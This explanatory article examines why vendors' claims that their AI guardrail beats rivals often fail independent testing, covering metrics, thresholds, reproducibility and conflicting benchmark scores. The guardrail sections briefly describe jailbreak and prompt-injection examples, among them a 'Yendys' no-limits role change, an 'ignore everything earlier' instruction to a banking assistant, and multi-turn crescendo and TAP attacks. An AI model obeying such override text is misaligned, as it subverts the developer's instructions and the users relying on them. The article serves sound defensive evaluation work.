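# Why comparative claims between AI guardrail products often fail independent reproduction

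## What guardrails do and what a claim of superiority asserts

An AI guardrail is a separate filter that checks a language model's inputs or outputs and blocks or flags some of them. Companies that run chatbots and AI agents use guardrails to stop people from extracting dangerous instructions and to catch text meant to hijack the model. Amazon, Microsoft and many smaller firms sell them, and vendors often publish tests in which their own product beats its rivals. Other testers often get different scores, and sometimes a different ranking. Nobody has counted how often a published ranking fails when an outsider repeats the same test, because outsiders rarely repeat one exactly. Most of the evidence is disagreement between different tests, which is weaker and harder to interpret.

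### Where the filter sits

Most production systems use one filter to check the user's prompt and another to check the main model's reply, according to *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026). *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, part of the manual for a guardrail service from Amazon's cloud business, explains that the service first checks the prompt against every policy the customer has switched on, all at the same time. If the prompt violates a policy, the user gets a preset message instead of the main model's answer. Otherwise, the service checks the answer too, then passes it on unchanged, replaces it with the preset message, or masks the sensitive details in it.

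Some products screen only prompts or only replies. Checking prompts first avoids running the main model on those that are blocked, but a prompt filter can't catch an innocent-looking request that produces a harmful reply. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, gives the example of an image generator that gets a benign request and returns an inappropriate picture.

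Guardrails come in two kinds. A specialised guardrail is a model or service built to filter text, such as Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma or Lakera Guard. A generalist guardrail is an ordinary language model, such as GPT or Claude, prompted to judge whether a text is harmful. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems of both kinds on the same test. On content moderation, the best of each kind caught about the same share of harmful text, and the specialised systems were typically about five times faster.

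### Three jobs

Content moderation means flagging text that requests or contains harmful material. A filter should flag a request for cruel jokes about a classmate but not a request for a birthday poem about the same classmate.

Jailbreak detection means flagging attempts to get a model to ignore its restrictions. In the manual for its Prompt Shields filter, Microsoft gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot that it must now be "Yendys", a chatbot with no limitations.

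Prompt-injection detection means flagging text meant to override the instructions an application's developer gave the model. In AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the user of a banking assistant tells it to ignore everything earlier and be a professional chef, then asks how to bake a pizza. Such text can also appear in an email or web page that the model reads during a task. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this indirect prompt injection.

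Vendors define these categories differently. AWS classes the pizza request as a prompt injection. Microsoft would class it under "user prompt attacks", a category it used to call jailbreak risk, and it has a separate category for instructions hidden in documents. Test sets differ too. The guardrail vendor NeuralTrust includes families named "prompt-injection" and "indirect" in its jailbreak test, whereas Waibl and colleagues score jailbreaks and prompt injections separately. So "best at jailbreak detection" can refer to two rather different tasks.

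### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a tester gives a guardrail 100 harmful prompts and 900 harmless ones. The guardrail flags 90 of the harmful prompts and 45 of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

All the usual measures come out of these four cells:

- Detection rate, also called recall: the share of harmful prompts that the guardrail flags, 90 / 100 = 90%.
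- False-positive rate: the share of harmless prompts that it wrongly flags, 45 / 900 = 5%. Some testers report the complement, specificity, which here is 95%.
- Precision: the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful, 90 / 135 = 67%.
- F1: the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.667 × 0.9 / (0.667 + 0.9) = 0.77.
- Accuracy: the share of all verdicts that are right, (90 + 855) / 1,000 = 94.5%.

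Accuracy is the least useful of these when harmful prompts are rare. A filter that never flagged anything would score 90% on this set.

Precision and F1 depend on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts as well as on the guardrail. If the same guardrail is tested on 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, and keeps its 90% detection rate and 5% false-positive rate, it flags 450 harmful prompts and 25 harmless ones. Its precision rises to 95% and its F1 to 0.92. Real test sets differ by about this much. Half the prompts in NeuralTrust's jailbreak test are attacks, while roughly 7% are toxic in ToxicChat, a public set of real user prompts that Artificial Analysis uses. F1 scores from these two test sets therefore can't be compared directly.

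Behind a guardrail's yes or no there is usually a number. Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, write the rule for a typical commercial service as a risk score S(y) for a text y and a threshold τ: the text passes if S(y) ≤ τ, and otherwise the guardrail withholds it. Moving τ trades one kind of error for the other. Say that a higher threshold makes the example guardrail flag only 75 harmful and 9 harmless prompts, and a lower one makes it flag 96 and 135. The same product now has three operating points:

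| Threshold | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| High | 75% | 1% |
| Middle | 90% | 5% |
| Low | 96% | 15% |

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under the curve, or AUC, summarizes it as a single number, equal to the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means perfect separation.

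AUC is attractive because it doesn't depend on a choice of threshold, but a deployed guardrail has to run at one. Joining the three points above with straight lines gives a high AUC, about 0.96, but more than four fifths of that area lies where the guardrail would block over 15% of harmless prompts, and few businesses would run it there. Some products don't have a full curve. NeuralTrust notes that Amazon's service returns one of four confidence levels and that Microsoft's returns only yes or no for jailbreaks. Neither rival therefore has an AUC to compare with NeuralTrust's own 0.991 on jailbreaks.

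### The parts of a comparative claim

A complete claim of superiority has seven parts: product A beats product B on measure M, with data D, labels L, settings S and product versions V. The table below compares a nearly complete claim from Waibl and colleagues with the sentence at the top of NeuralTrust's results.

| Part | Waibl and colleagues | NeuralTrust's headline |
|---|---|---|
| A, the winner | Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | NeuralTrust |
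| B, the loser | Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | AWS Bedrock Guardrails |
| M, the measure | Detection rate, 94.9% against 93.1%, with both false-positive rates below 1% | 18 percentage points ahead on jailbreak detection |
| D, the data | 1,400 prompts: 100 in each of 11 harm categories, 300 harmless | Not in the sentence |
| L, the labels | Two authors approved every prompt and left out borderline cases | Not in the sentence |
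| S, the settings | Qwen3Guard in "strict" mode, each model in its native input format, mean of five runs | "matched false-positive rates" |
| V, the versions | The model releases named under A and B | Not in the sentence |

The longer claim is also the more modest one. It concerns a gap of 1.8 points, or about 20 of the 1,100 harmful prompts.

NeuralTrust's page supplies much of what its headline lacks. The data are 21,600 prompts in nine languages, labeled according to the company's own categories. NeuralTrust calls this a home-field advantage and describes the results as indicative, not a definitive ranking. The threshold for its own product is 0.85. The results table doesn't fully support the word "matched", because the false-positive rate is 2.3% for NeuralTrust and 0.0% for Amazon's service, which on 10,800 harmless prompts means about 250 false alarms against at most five. NeuralTrust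 might well keep most of its lead at an equal rate, but the table doesn't test that. The table names the two rival products but not their versions, although the page dates the run to July 2026.

Other advertisements are less specific. AIShield, the AI security business of the engineering company Bosch, writes that its Guardian product "significantly outperforms competing enterprise guardrail solutions", but doesn't name those competitors. AWS's product page, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, advertises "industry-leading safety protections". Its most precise figure, "up to 99% accuracy", is for a feature that identifies correct model responses, not one that catches attacks.

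The parts that advertisements leave out, such as the rule for labeling prompts, can each change the result. Waibl and colleagues label a harmless question wrapped in jailbreak language as benign, because they want to measure harmful intent. Under that rule, Lakera Guard detects 95.3% of jailbreaks and has a false-positive rate of 81.9%. A tester who counted every jailbreak wrapper as an attack would score many of those false positives as correct detections.

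Settings matter at least as much. AWS warns that some ways of calling Amazon's service require the developer to put tags around the user's text, and that without them the prompt-attack filter does not screen the text at all. A tester who missed this warning would report a detection rate near zero. With a generalist model, the wording of the prompt is also a setting. Kumar and colleagues, who work for the guardrail vendor Enkrypt AI, gave GPT-4o a short instruction and then a more detailed one, and its F1 on one set of jailbreaks rose from 0.82 to 0.91. The names of settings are also misleading. Qwen3Guard's "strict" mode flags more text because it counts the verdict "Controversial" as harmful, whereas NeuralTrust's "strict" threshold flags less because it catches only high-confidence cases.

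A tester may be unable to pin down a guardrail's version. AWS periodically updates the models behind its guardrails, and the updates apply automatically, so two tests of "Bedrock Guardrails" a few months apart may evaluate different models.

Artificial Analysis comes close to full disclosure. It published the prompt text for each model, the number of items it used from each of three public test sets (7,232 in all) and how it turned each model's answers into a verdict of safe or unsafe. It did this work in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of the guardrails in the comparison. That is a reason to check the result, and the disclosure makes checking feasible. Artificial Analysis also says there is "no common standard" for evaluating guardrails, so vendors who disclose less aren't breaking any rule.

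### Reproduction and replication

An outside party can check a comparative claim by reproducing it or by replicating it. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, and replicability as getting consistent results across studies that each gathered their own data. To reproduce a guardrail comparison, the outside party keeps D, L, S and V fixed and checks whether A still beats B. To replicate it, they replace D with new data, usually with new labels, and ideally keep the settings and versions the same.

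Usage of the term "replicability" varies. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-Driven Research* (2023) reports that the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body for computer scientists, uses it for any result that a different team obtains with a different experimental setup. That would cover a change of threshold as well as a change of data, so with guardrails it helps to know which one a tester changed.

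When a reproduction fails, either the original result or its description is flawed, or the product has since changed. The description may well be the problem. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) cites an attempt to reproduce 255 machine learning papers, in which 85% of results were reproduced when the original authors helped and 4% when they did not reply. Authors who trusted their results may have been more willing to help, so the gap may overstate the effect of their help. It still suggests that many failures come from missing details. If a guardrail vendor keeps its test set private, as NeuralTrust does with its jailbreak suite, outsiders cannot attempt a reproduction without its cooperation.

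A result can be reproduced and still be wrong. If the labels are wrong, running the evaluation again with the same labels returns the same scores. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) makes this point about errors in code, data and descriptions generally. In the terms of *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020), running the same code on the same data supports a claim only about that code and that data. Supporting a broader claim requires new data.

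A failed replication on new data undermines the broad claim that A is the better product, which is usually what a buyer cares about, but not the narrower claim that A did better on the original data. The new test may also have caused the failure by using different labels or a badly configured rival. The National Academies caution that non-replication doesn't always mean something went wrong, and that the outcome is often a matter of degree. For example, an 18-point lead might shrink to five points on other prompts, which would neither confirm nor refute the original claim.

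Most second tests of guardrails are looser than either kind of check, because the new tester changes the data, labels, settings and versions all at once. Amazon's service catches 74.1% of attacks in NeuralTrust's jailbreak test and 5.7% in *Comprehensive benchmark for prompt injection detection across languages*, a leaderboard on which a product from another vendor, GuardionAI, comes first. This isn't a failed reproduction, since NeuralTrust used its own prompts, and so much changed between the two tests that the figures alone can't show what caused the gap.

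## Machine learning gains that disappeared under equal tuning

Machine learning researchers have studied a simpler version of the problem with guardrail comparisons. Several teams have retested methods from subfields where each new method had supposedly beaten the last, comparing them side by side and tuning each with similar effort. Most of the reported progress shrank to a few points or vanished.

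That effort goes into hyperparameters, the settings a researcher fixes before training begins. The learning rate, for example, controls how far each training step moves the model's weights. A baseline is the existing method that a paper compares its new method with. Matched tuning means giving both methods the same effort and budget for finding good settings. This seems only fair, but researchers' incentives discourage it. People who invent a method keep adjusting it until it works, and they have no similar reason to keep adjusting the baseline.

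### How extra tuning produces a lead

Suppose two methods are equally good. Each choice of settings shifts a method's score by a random amount drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point. A researcher tries n settings and reports the best score.

The probability that a single trial scores less than x points above average is Φ(x), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the probability that all n trials do is Φ(x)ⁿ. For x = 2, Φ(x) is 0.9772. The probability that every trial scores less than two points above average is therefore 0.9772⁵, or 89%, for five trials and 0.9772⁵⁰, or 32%, for 50 trials. A researcher who tries 50 settings thus has a 68% chance of at least one score more than two points above average, compared with 11% for a researcher who tries five.

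The mean of the best score is the integral of x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ over all x, where φ is the normal density. It comes to:

| Settings tried | Best score, in points above average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 50 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

If the new method gets 50 trials and the baseline gets five, the new method leads by about 1.1 points on average even if it is no better. It also comes out ahead in 50/55, or 91%, of such comparisons, because each of the 55 trials is equally likely to be the best and 50 of them belong to the new method. If the baseline runs only once, at its default settings, the average lead is about 2.2 points.

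These leads grow in proportion to the noise, and changing the settings often moves scores by far more than one point. Anand, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Black Magic in Deep Learning*, trained a small image classifier with 320 random combinations of settings. Its accuracy averaged 41.8%, with a standard deviation of 24.3 points. Scores that spread out won't follow a normal curve, so the table doesn't apply to them directly, but extra trials give the same kind of advantage. Skill can matter as well as the number of trials. When the team asked 31 people to tune the same classifier for up to two hours each, more experienced people got better results, and even among the experts, final accuracy differed by as much as five points.

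The calculation covers two situations. In the first, the settings make a real difference, so the high score is real, but the method gets credit for what the tuning achieved. In the second, the scores vary by luck on one particular test set, and the lead shrinks on new data. An exact reproduction can miss both problems because it repeats the same settings on the same test set.

### Metric learning

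The most thorough case is metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together and dissimilar ones far apart. Image search and face verification rely on it. Most new methods are loss functions, the formulas that measure how well the network is doing during training. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) examined four years of papers, many of which claimed to more than double the accuracy of the contrastive loss, which dates from 2006.

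Musgrave and colleagues found that the papers had often changed much more than the loss function. One widely cited paper from 2017 used a network called ResNet50, while its competitors used the older GoogleNet. Before any metric learning, ResNet50 scored 48.7% on a standard set of bird photos, against 41.1% for GoogleNet. Some papers described a simple way of cropping the training images, but their code used a more sophisticated one that helps against overfitting. In the code for a 2019 paper, the researchers froze some of the network's parameters without mentioning it in the paper. By their own account, freezing them added two points on the bird photos.

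In most of the papers, researchers also tuned on the test set. They usually trained on half of the image classes and tested on the other half, with no separate validation set for choosing settings. They checked test accuracy at intervals during training and reported the highest value, so the test set no longer provided an independent measure of performance.

Some of the baselines' low scores seem to come from a 2016 paper whose implementation used only N/2 pairs from each batch of N images, which would be 16 of the 496 possible pairs in a batch of 32. For another classic formula, the triplet loss, the same paper set a key parameter to 1, when the best value is usually around 0.1. Later papers mostly copied the low scores instead of running the baselines themselves.

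For their own comparison, Musgrave and colleagues gave every method the same network, image cropping and batch size. They then tuned each loss function with 50 rounds of Bayesian search, which uses earlier results to choose the next settings to try. Each round used four-fold cross-validation. They split the training classes into four parts, trained on three and measured accuracy on the fourth, repeating this until each part had been held out once. They did not use the test classes in the search. They then trained each method ten times with its best settings and reported averages with confidence intervals. The table gives the share of test images whose nearest neighbor belonged to the same class.

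| | Birds (CUB200) | Cars (Cars196) | Products (SOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before metric learning | 51.1% | 46.9% | 50.7% |
| Contrastive loss (2006) | 68.1% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Triplet loss (2006) | 64.2% | 79.1% | 72.7% |
| Best newer method | 67.7% | 85.5% | 76.2% |
| Worst newer method | 63.2% | 78.5% | 71.0% |

On the bird photos, the 2006 contrastive loss beat all 12 newer methods. On cars and products, the best newer method led it by 3.7 and 3.1 points. Those leads are well outside the confidence intervals, mostly within half a point either way, so some progress was real, though far short of a doubling. The best newer method on both cars and products came from face verification, a neighboring field that metric learning papers had left out of their comparisons.

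Musgrave and colleagues fixed so many things at once that their result doesn't show how much of the original exaggeration came from tuning alone. Using the same settings for every method also didn't give each one an equal chance to be tuned well. For example, the method FastAP came last on two of the three data sets with batches of 32 images, but it caught up with the others on the bird photos with batches of 256.

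### The same pattern in other subfields

Recommender systems pick films or products for each user. *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019) examined 18 neural-network methods from leading conferences, seven of which could be reproduced with reasonable effort. Simple methods, such as recommending what similar users liked, often beat six of those seven. An extended study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), covered 26 papers, 12 of them reproducible. Nearest-neighbor and similarly simple methods beat eight of the 12, and the count rose to 11 when well-established linear models were included.

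One method from the first study, Collaborative Memory Networks (CMN), shows how a result can be reproduced and still not support the claim. The re-testers reproduced the published results on all three data sets, but the original paper did not report how the baselines were tuned. When the re-testers tuned each simple baseline for 35 trials, one baseline put the right item among its top five recommendations in 70.2% of cases on Pinterest data, against 68.7% for CMN. On data from the review site Epinions, CMN scored 42.0%, while recommending the most popular items to everybody scored 54.3%.

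These studies aren't perfectly even-handed. In the extended study, the baselines got a fresh search of 50 trials, while all but one of the neural methods were run with their published settings. That is defensible, since the original researchers had chosen those settings for the same data, but nobody knows how many trials they had used. There were also up to 13 baselines, and taking the best of 13 baselines gives some of the same built-in advantage as taking the best of 13 trials. On the other hand, the code for at least five neural methods used the test data to set the length of training, which had inflated their original scores.

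Weak baselines also spread to later papers. Neural Collaborative Filtering, published in 2017, became the standard baseline for later neural methods, though tuned non-neural methods matched or beat it on both of its data sets. CVAE, another 2017 method, did improve on its neural predecessor, CDL, as reported, but simple hybrid methods beat both on three of four data sets.

In response, the main conference on recommender systems opened a track for reproducibility papers in 2020. *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (Said, 2026) reviewed the 51 papers the track had accepted by 2025. It found that documentation and transparency had improved, but that the papers kept relying on the same few data sets, algorithms and evaluation protocols.

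Something similar happened in language modeling before today's large models. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) used an automatic tuner to compare the LSTM, a long-established type of network for processing text, with newer designs. The well-tuned LSTM outperformed them and set new records on two standard benchmarks. Some later researchers adopted the practice. *Mogrifier LSTM* (2019) introduces a new variant and tunes both it and the plain LSTM with the same automatic search, although the variant has two extra settings. Anand and colleagues cite a comparable finding by Lucic and colleagues about generative adversarial networks, a family of image generators. After enough tuning, supposedly novel models performed about as well as existing ones.

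Published scores for image classifiers that learn from small data sets show whether the specialized methods or the baseline got the tuning. *Tune It or Don't Use It* (Brigato, Barz and colleagues, 2021) compared eight methods designed for small data sets with ordinary training. The team gave every method, including the baseline, between 100 and 250 tuning trials on each of six data sets and chose settings on validation data. Ordinary training averaged 67.9% accuracy and beat seven of the eight methods.

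Brigato and colleagues then compared their scores with those in the original papers. Their baseline, ordinary training, scored 6 to 18 points higher than the published versions of it. Their scores for the new methods ranged from about two points below the published ones to about five above. The original researchers had evidently tuned their own methods fairly well and left the baseline near its defaults. Deep Hybrid Networks went from a published lead of about eight points over the baseline to a deficit of about four. The two tests used slightly different images, but the difference was too small to explain a 12-point swing.

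### Re-tests from 2025 and 2026

These examples are several years old, and one might hope that researchers had learned from them. The more recent record is mixed.

An optimizer is the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights during training. AdamW has been the standard choice for language models, and a series of papers have claimed that replacing it speeds up training by 1.4 to 2 times. Wen, Hall and colleagues tested ten alternatives on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025). For each optimizer, they varied one setting at a time over a grid, kept a change if it reduced the model's prediction error by more than a small threshold, and repeated this until no change helped. They did this in full for six combinations of model size and amount of training data. For six more, they retuned only the settings whose best values shifted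 with scale, and for the largest models they extrapolated the best values with a fitted formula.

If AdamW needs 1.3 times as much text as another optimizer to reach the same error, the other optimizer's speedup is 1.3. By this measure, no alternative exceeded 1.4 against a well-tuned AdamW, and the best ones fell to about 1.1 on the largest models. At that size, the advantage no longer showed up on downstream tests, where AdamW averaged 67.2% and Muon, one of the leading alternatives, averaged 67.0%.

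Several papers claiming speedups over AdamW had taken its settings from a recipe published with GPT-3. On a small model, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast, a gain as large as most of those claimed. Wen and colleagues point out that the published speedup closest to their own measurement was for Soap, one of the few optimizers whose inventors had tuned the baseline separately. They list but did not check the nearly twofold speedup over AdamW that *The Sharpness Disparity Principle in Transformers for Accelerating Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) reports from using different learning rates in different parts of the network.

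Two of their findings complicate the advice to tune equally. First, optimizers can need quite different settings. The best value for a setting called weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW, so giving both the same value, as earlier papers often did, handicaps at least one. Second, equal tuning wasn't always enough. Sophia's inventors had tuned AdamW's learning rate properly, but their code did not fully shuffle the training text, which lowered AdamW's best learning rate. With properly shuffled text, Sophia had no significant speedup on models under half a billion parameters.

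Even careful re-testers disagree. Wen and colleagues ranked Muon above an optimizer called Mars, while a parallel study by Semenov and colleagues found the reverse. Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement largely to batch size. They trained on at least 400,000 tokens of text at a time, while the other team's most thoroughly tuned experiments used 100,000 or fewer. They suspect the batch sizes differed because of the choice of hardware. If batch size does explain the disagreement, both rankings could be right for the batch sizes tested.

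Inventors of competing optimizers have reported conflicting results. *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget* (2025) recounts that the researchers who introduced Lion found it better than AdamW, while those who introduced Sophia found AdamW slightly better than Lion, and Sophia better than both. The paper suggests that inventors have a "familiarity advantage" because they have spent months learning to tune their own method but know its rivals only from the literature. This advantage can arise without bad faith, and counting tuning trials wouldn't remove it.

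Reinforcement learning for mathematical reasoning, which rewards a model for correct answers, came under scrutiny in the same year. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) re-evaluated models that other teams had released, without retraining them, under equal conditions. They used the same hardware and software for every model, allowed enough room for long answers, chose the sampling settings that suited each model best, and ran the smaller tests ten times.

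The repeats mattered because AIME 2024, one of the most popular tests, has only 30 problems. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, and the same model's score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. With a standard deviation of five points, the best of five runs typically scores almost six points above the average.

Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several tests for three of their models. In the re-test, the three scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 28.7% for the model they started from. Another model, FastCuRL, scored 36.3%, which was 7.6 points above the starting model. Its lead shrank to 4.7 points on the following year's AIME problems, and Hochlehnert and colleagues suspect overfitting to the older test. All of these models were small, with 1.5 billion parameters. The finding concerns particular published recipes and is weak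 evidence about reinforcement learning at the leading AI companies.

Bias mitigation tries to make a model equally reliable for different groups of people. In *FairPrep*, Schelter, He and colleagues (2019) inspected the code of an earlier comparison and found that it tuned the bias-reducing methods but not the baselines, and chose the settings using the test set. The newest re-examination, *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026), compared methods on seven image data sets. It searched separately for the best settings of each method on each data set, which took more than 10,000 hours on high-end graphics processors. Most of the specialised methods did not significantly outperform ordinary training when accuracy counted as well as fairness.

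Their results also show how selection can make a method look better than it is. A method called DFR looked better than ordinary training for both groups on all seven data sets when the team judged it on the validation data they had used to select models. On fresh test data, this held for only two.

### Gains that survived, and the value of easy tuning

Some gains remained after equal tuning. Among the methods for small image sets, Harmonic Networks still beat ordinary training on four of the six data sets, with an average accuracy of 68.7% against 67.9%. In the recommender study, the neural method Mult-VAE clearly beat every nearest-neighbor baseline, and on one data set it also beat all the other non-neural methods. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that DeepScaleR, a model trained with reinforcement learning, improved robustly on its starting point, from 28.7% to 37.0% on AIME 2024 and from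 22.3% to 30.3% on the 2025 problems.

Supervised fine-tuning, in which a smaller model learns from worked solutions written by a stronger one, produced larger and more consistent gains. OpenThinker, a model trained this way, scored 26.0% on the 2025 problems compared with 7.3% for its baseline, a gap too large to be plausibly explained by lucky tuning.

The main method whose gains held up in the bias study was a general-purpose technique that randomly distorts the training images. It improved results for both groups on all seven data sets, in both validation and testing. But it narrowed the accuracy gap between groups on only two data sets and widened it slightly or moderately on the other five, so it isn't quite a fairness method. Some purpose-built methods did much better on a particular fairness measure but lost accuracy, which a user who cares most about that measure might accept. Whether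 a gain holds up therefore depends partly on which measures the re-tester chooses.

A more fundamental objection is that few users need to know how methods compare after extensive equal tuning, because most can't run 250 trials. A method that works well straight away is better for them than one that needs a long search, but a comparison that tunes both to the limit doesn't show this.

The earlier calculation can show when the objection holds. Suppose method A's scores vary by one point with its settings, as before, and method B scores one point above A's average whatever its settings. With up to three trials, A's best score is lower than B's on average. With four trials it is about equal to B's, at 1.03 points above A's average, and with 50 it is 1.25 points higher than B's. B is therefore better for a user who has time for only a few trials, and A is better for a user who has time for many.

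Some evidence suggests that methods differ in how easy they are to tune. Wen and colleagues found that Muon needed only its learning rate retuned as models and training data grew, while AdamW also needed new values for its warmup period, weight decay and batch size. The follow-up, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), measures ease of tuning as well as speedup, reporting how much the best learning rate changes between model sizes. Ordinary training on small image datasets appears to be hard to tune. Brigato and colleagues found that its best settings lay close to a region where training breaks down, so a cautious user could easily miss them.

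I think this objection is right about what users need, but it doesn't rescue the original papers.

To show that a method is easy to tune, researchers need to give it and the baseline the same small tuning budget, perhaps at several sizes, and report both scores. If they tune their own method at length and leave the baseline at its default settings, they have tested neither ease of tuning nor peak performance.

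### How far the analogy reaches

These studies don't show how often guardrail claims fail, because nobody chose the subfields at random. Researchers tend to re-examine a field when they already suspect its results, and a re-test that overturns four years of progress makes a more attractive paper than one that confirms it.

Musgrave and colleagues could retrain the triplet loss with a better parameter because the formula was public, but a company that compares its guardrail with Amazon's cannot retrain Amazon's model. It can change only the settings that Amazon exposes, such as the threshold for blocking a text. A buyer who compares the two products can change only the exposed settings in both.

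Unequal tuning matters less to a buyer than to a researcher. It spoils a researcher's comparison of two ideas, but a buyer wants to know which finished product is better. If one vendor spent two years training its guardrail and another spent two months, the extra work is part of what the buyer is paying for. That work makes the comparison misleading only if the vendor tried version after version against the test's own prompts and published the best score.

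Guardrail comparisons most closely resemble these machine learning comparisons in how the products are configured. A vendor can try 50 thresholds or prompt wordings for its own product and run the rival once with its default settings. The vendor's engineers also know their own product far better than the rival's, just as an optimizer's inventors do. The reasoning study by Hochlehnert and colleagues is the closest example of how to test guardrails fairly, because they used only finished models and changed only how they ran them.

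Configuring guardrail products equally well also takes much less computing than training models equally well. The extended recommender study required 41,000 trained models and 253 days of computing. A guardrail tester has nothing to train and can try another setting by rerunning the test prompts. If the product returns a risk score for each text, the tester can compare every possible threshold from a single run.

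## Conflicting scores for the same guardrail products

Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails caught 87.2% of harmful prompts in one vendor's test and 5.7% of attacks in another's. Differences in configuration probably explain some of this gap. But one vendor was testing for harmful prompts and the other for attacks, so using the same configuration would not have been enough to make their figures match.

### Four tests of three products

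Lakera, which sells Lakera Guard, runs the Prompt Injection Test (PINT). According to the project's documentation (Lakera, 2024), PINT has 3,007 English inputs. Some are prompt injections and jailbreaks from public collections and Lakera's own database. The rest are harmless: chat messages, public documents, and "hard negatives" that resemble attacks. Lakera keeps the data private so that vendors can't train on them, but outsiders can request access.

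GuardionAI's leaderboard covers only attacks on the model, in 30 categories, using three methods. Zero-shot attacks are single messages. Crescendo attacks begin with harmless messages and escalate over several turns. TAP (tree of attacks with pruning) automatically writes many versions of an attack and refines the ones that work best on a model. The leaderboard is undated, appears to be on a staging site and still contains placeholder text. Four of its eight products, including Lakera Guard, have no scores. The figures may therefore be provisional, but GuardionAI's *Agent Security Benchmark*, an overview page, advertises them as independent and puts the company's own product first.

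The third test comes from the Chinese company that makes DKnownAI Guard. In *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,018 entries from eight public collections of attacks and harmful requests and reviewed every label by hand. Their own product came first, with a detection rate of 96.5% and a false-positive rate of 9.6%.

Of the four testers, only Waibl and colleagues don't sell a guardrail. Besides the 1,400 content-moderation prompts described earlier, they tested jailbreak detection with 19,049 prompts from four data sets and prompt-injection detection with 2,228 from two. They built one of the jailbreak sets themselves by disguising 720 plain requests, 100 of them harmless, in up to nine ways each. They ran Lakera Guard on all three tasks but tested only one of Microsoft's filters and nothing from Amazon.

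In the table, a pair of figures gives the detection rate and then the false-positive rate.

| Test | Date | Filters counted | Amazon | Microsoft | Lakera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PINT, by Lakera (PINT Score, not a detection rate) | April 2024 to February 2025 | Microsoft: Prompt Shields for user prompts and documents. Others: not listed | 92.8% | 84.3% | 98.1% |
| GuardionAI | Undated | Only prompt-injection and jailbreak filters | 5.7% / 0.3% | 27.9% / 2.4% | No score |
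| Li and colleagues | April 2026 | Any attack or content filter | 87.2% / 10.2% | 83.9% / 14.5% | 95.3% / 12.7% |
| Waibl and colleagues, jailbreaks | June 2026 | Lakera's default policy | Not tested | Not tested | 95.3% / 81.9% |
| Waibl and colleagues, prompt injection | June 2026 | Lakera's default policy | Not tested | Not tested | 95.6% / 14.4% |
| Waibl and colleagues, content moderation of prompts | June 2026 | Lakera's default policy, Microsoft's text-analysis filter | Not tested | 52.9% / 1.7% | 89.6% / 20.3% |

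These tests used different data, labels, settings and probably product versions, so none of them reproduces another or even cleanly replicates it on new data.

The "Microsoft" column mixes results from two products. Lakera and GuardionAI tested Prompt Shields, which screens for attacks. Waibl and colleagues tested a separate filter that screens for harmful content, in a single run that they call indicative. Li and colleagues ran both and counted a prompt as caught if either one flagged it.

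The PINT Score can't be ranked beside the other figures because Lakera's documentation lists the scores without a formula. A filter that catches 5.7% of attacks and never raises a false alarm would get 92.8% on plain accuracy if 7.6% of the inputs were attacks, because it would correctly pass all the harmless ones. It would get 53% if the score were the average of its accuracy on attacks and its accuracy on harmless inputs. Without the formula, readers can't tell whether Amazon's 92.8% is compatible with a very low detection rate. Lakera says only that the ratio of harmless to malicious inputs closely mirrors what it sees in practice.

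Comparing the order of the products within each test is safer. Lakera Guard ranks first, Amazon second and Microsoft third, both in PINT and by detection rate in the test by Li and colleagues. This is only weak evidence for that order. Lakera tested Microsoft's filter ten months before Amazon's, and Li and colleagues found that Amazon had a lower false-positive rate than Lakera. GuardionAI ranks Microsoft well ahead of Amazon.

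### Amazon's two detection rates

Bedrock Guardrails combines separate filters for prompt attacks, hate, insults, sexual content, violence and misconduct. Li and colleagues counted a prompt as caught if any of these filters flagged it. GuardionAI switched on only the filters for prompt injection and jailbreaks, to isolate attack detection.

The data that Li and colleagues used contain many requests that are harmful but aren't attacks on the model. One of their eight collections consists of toxic questions, and several others mix harmful questions with jailbreaks. If someone simply asks how to commit a crime, Amazon's misconduct filter should flag the question, but its attack filter should not. The 87.2% is therefore a score for the whole bundle on mixed data, while the 5.7% is a score for one part of it on attacks alone.

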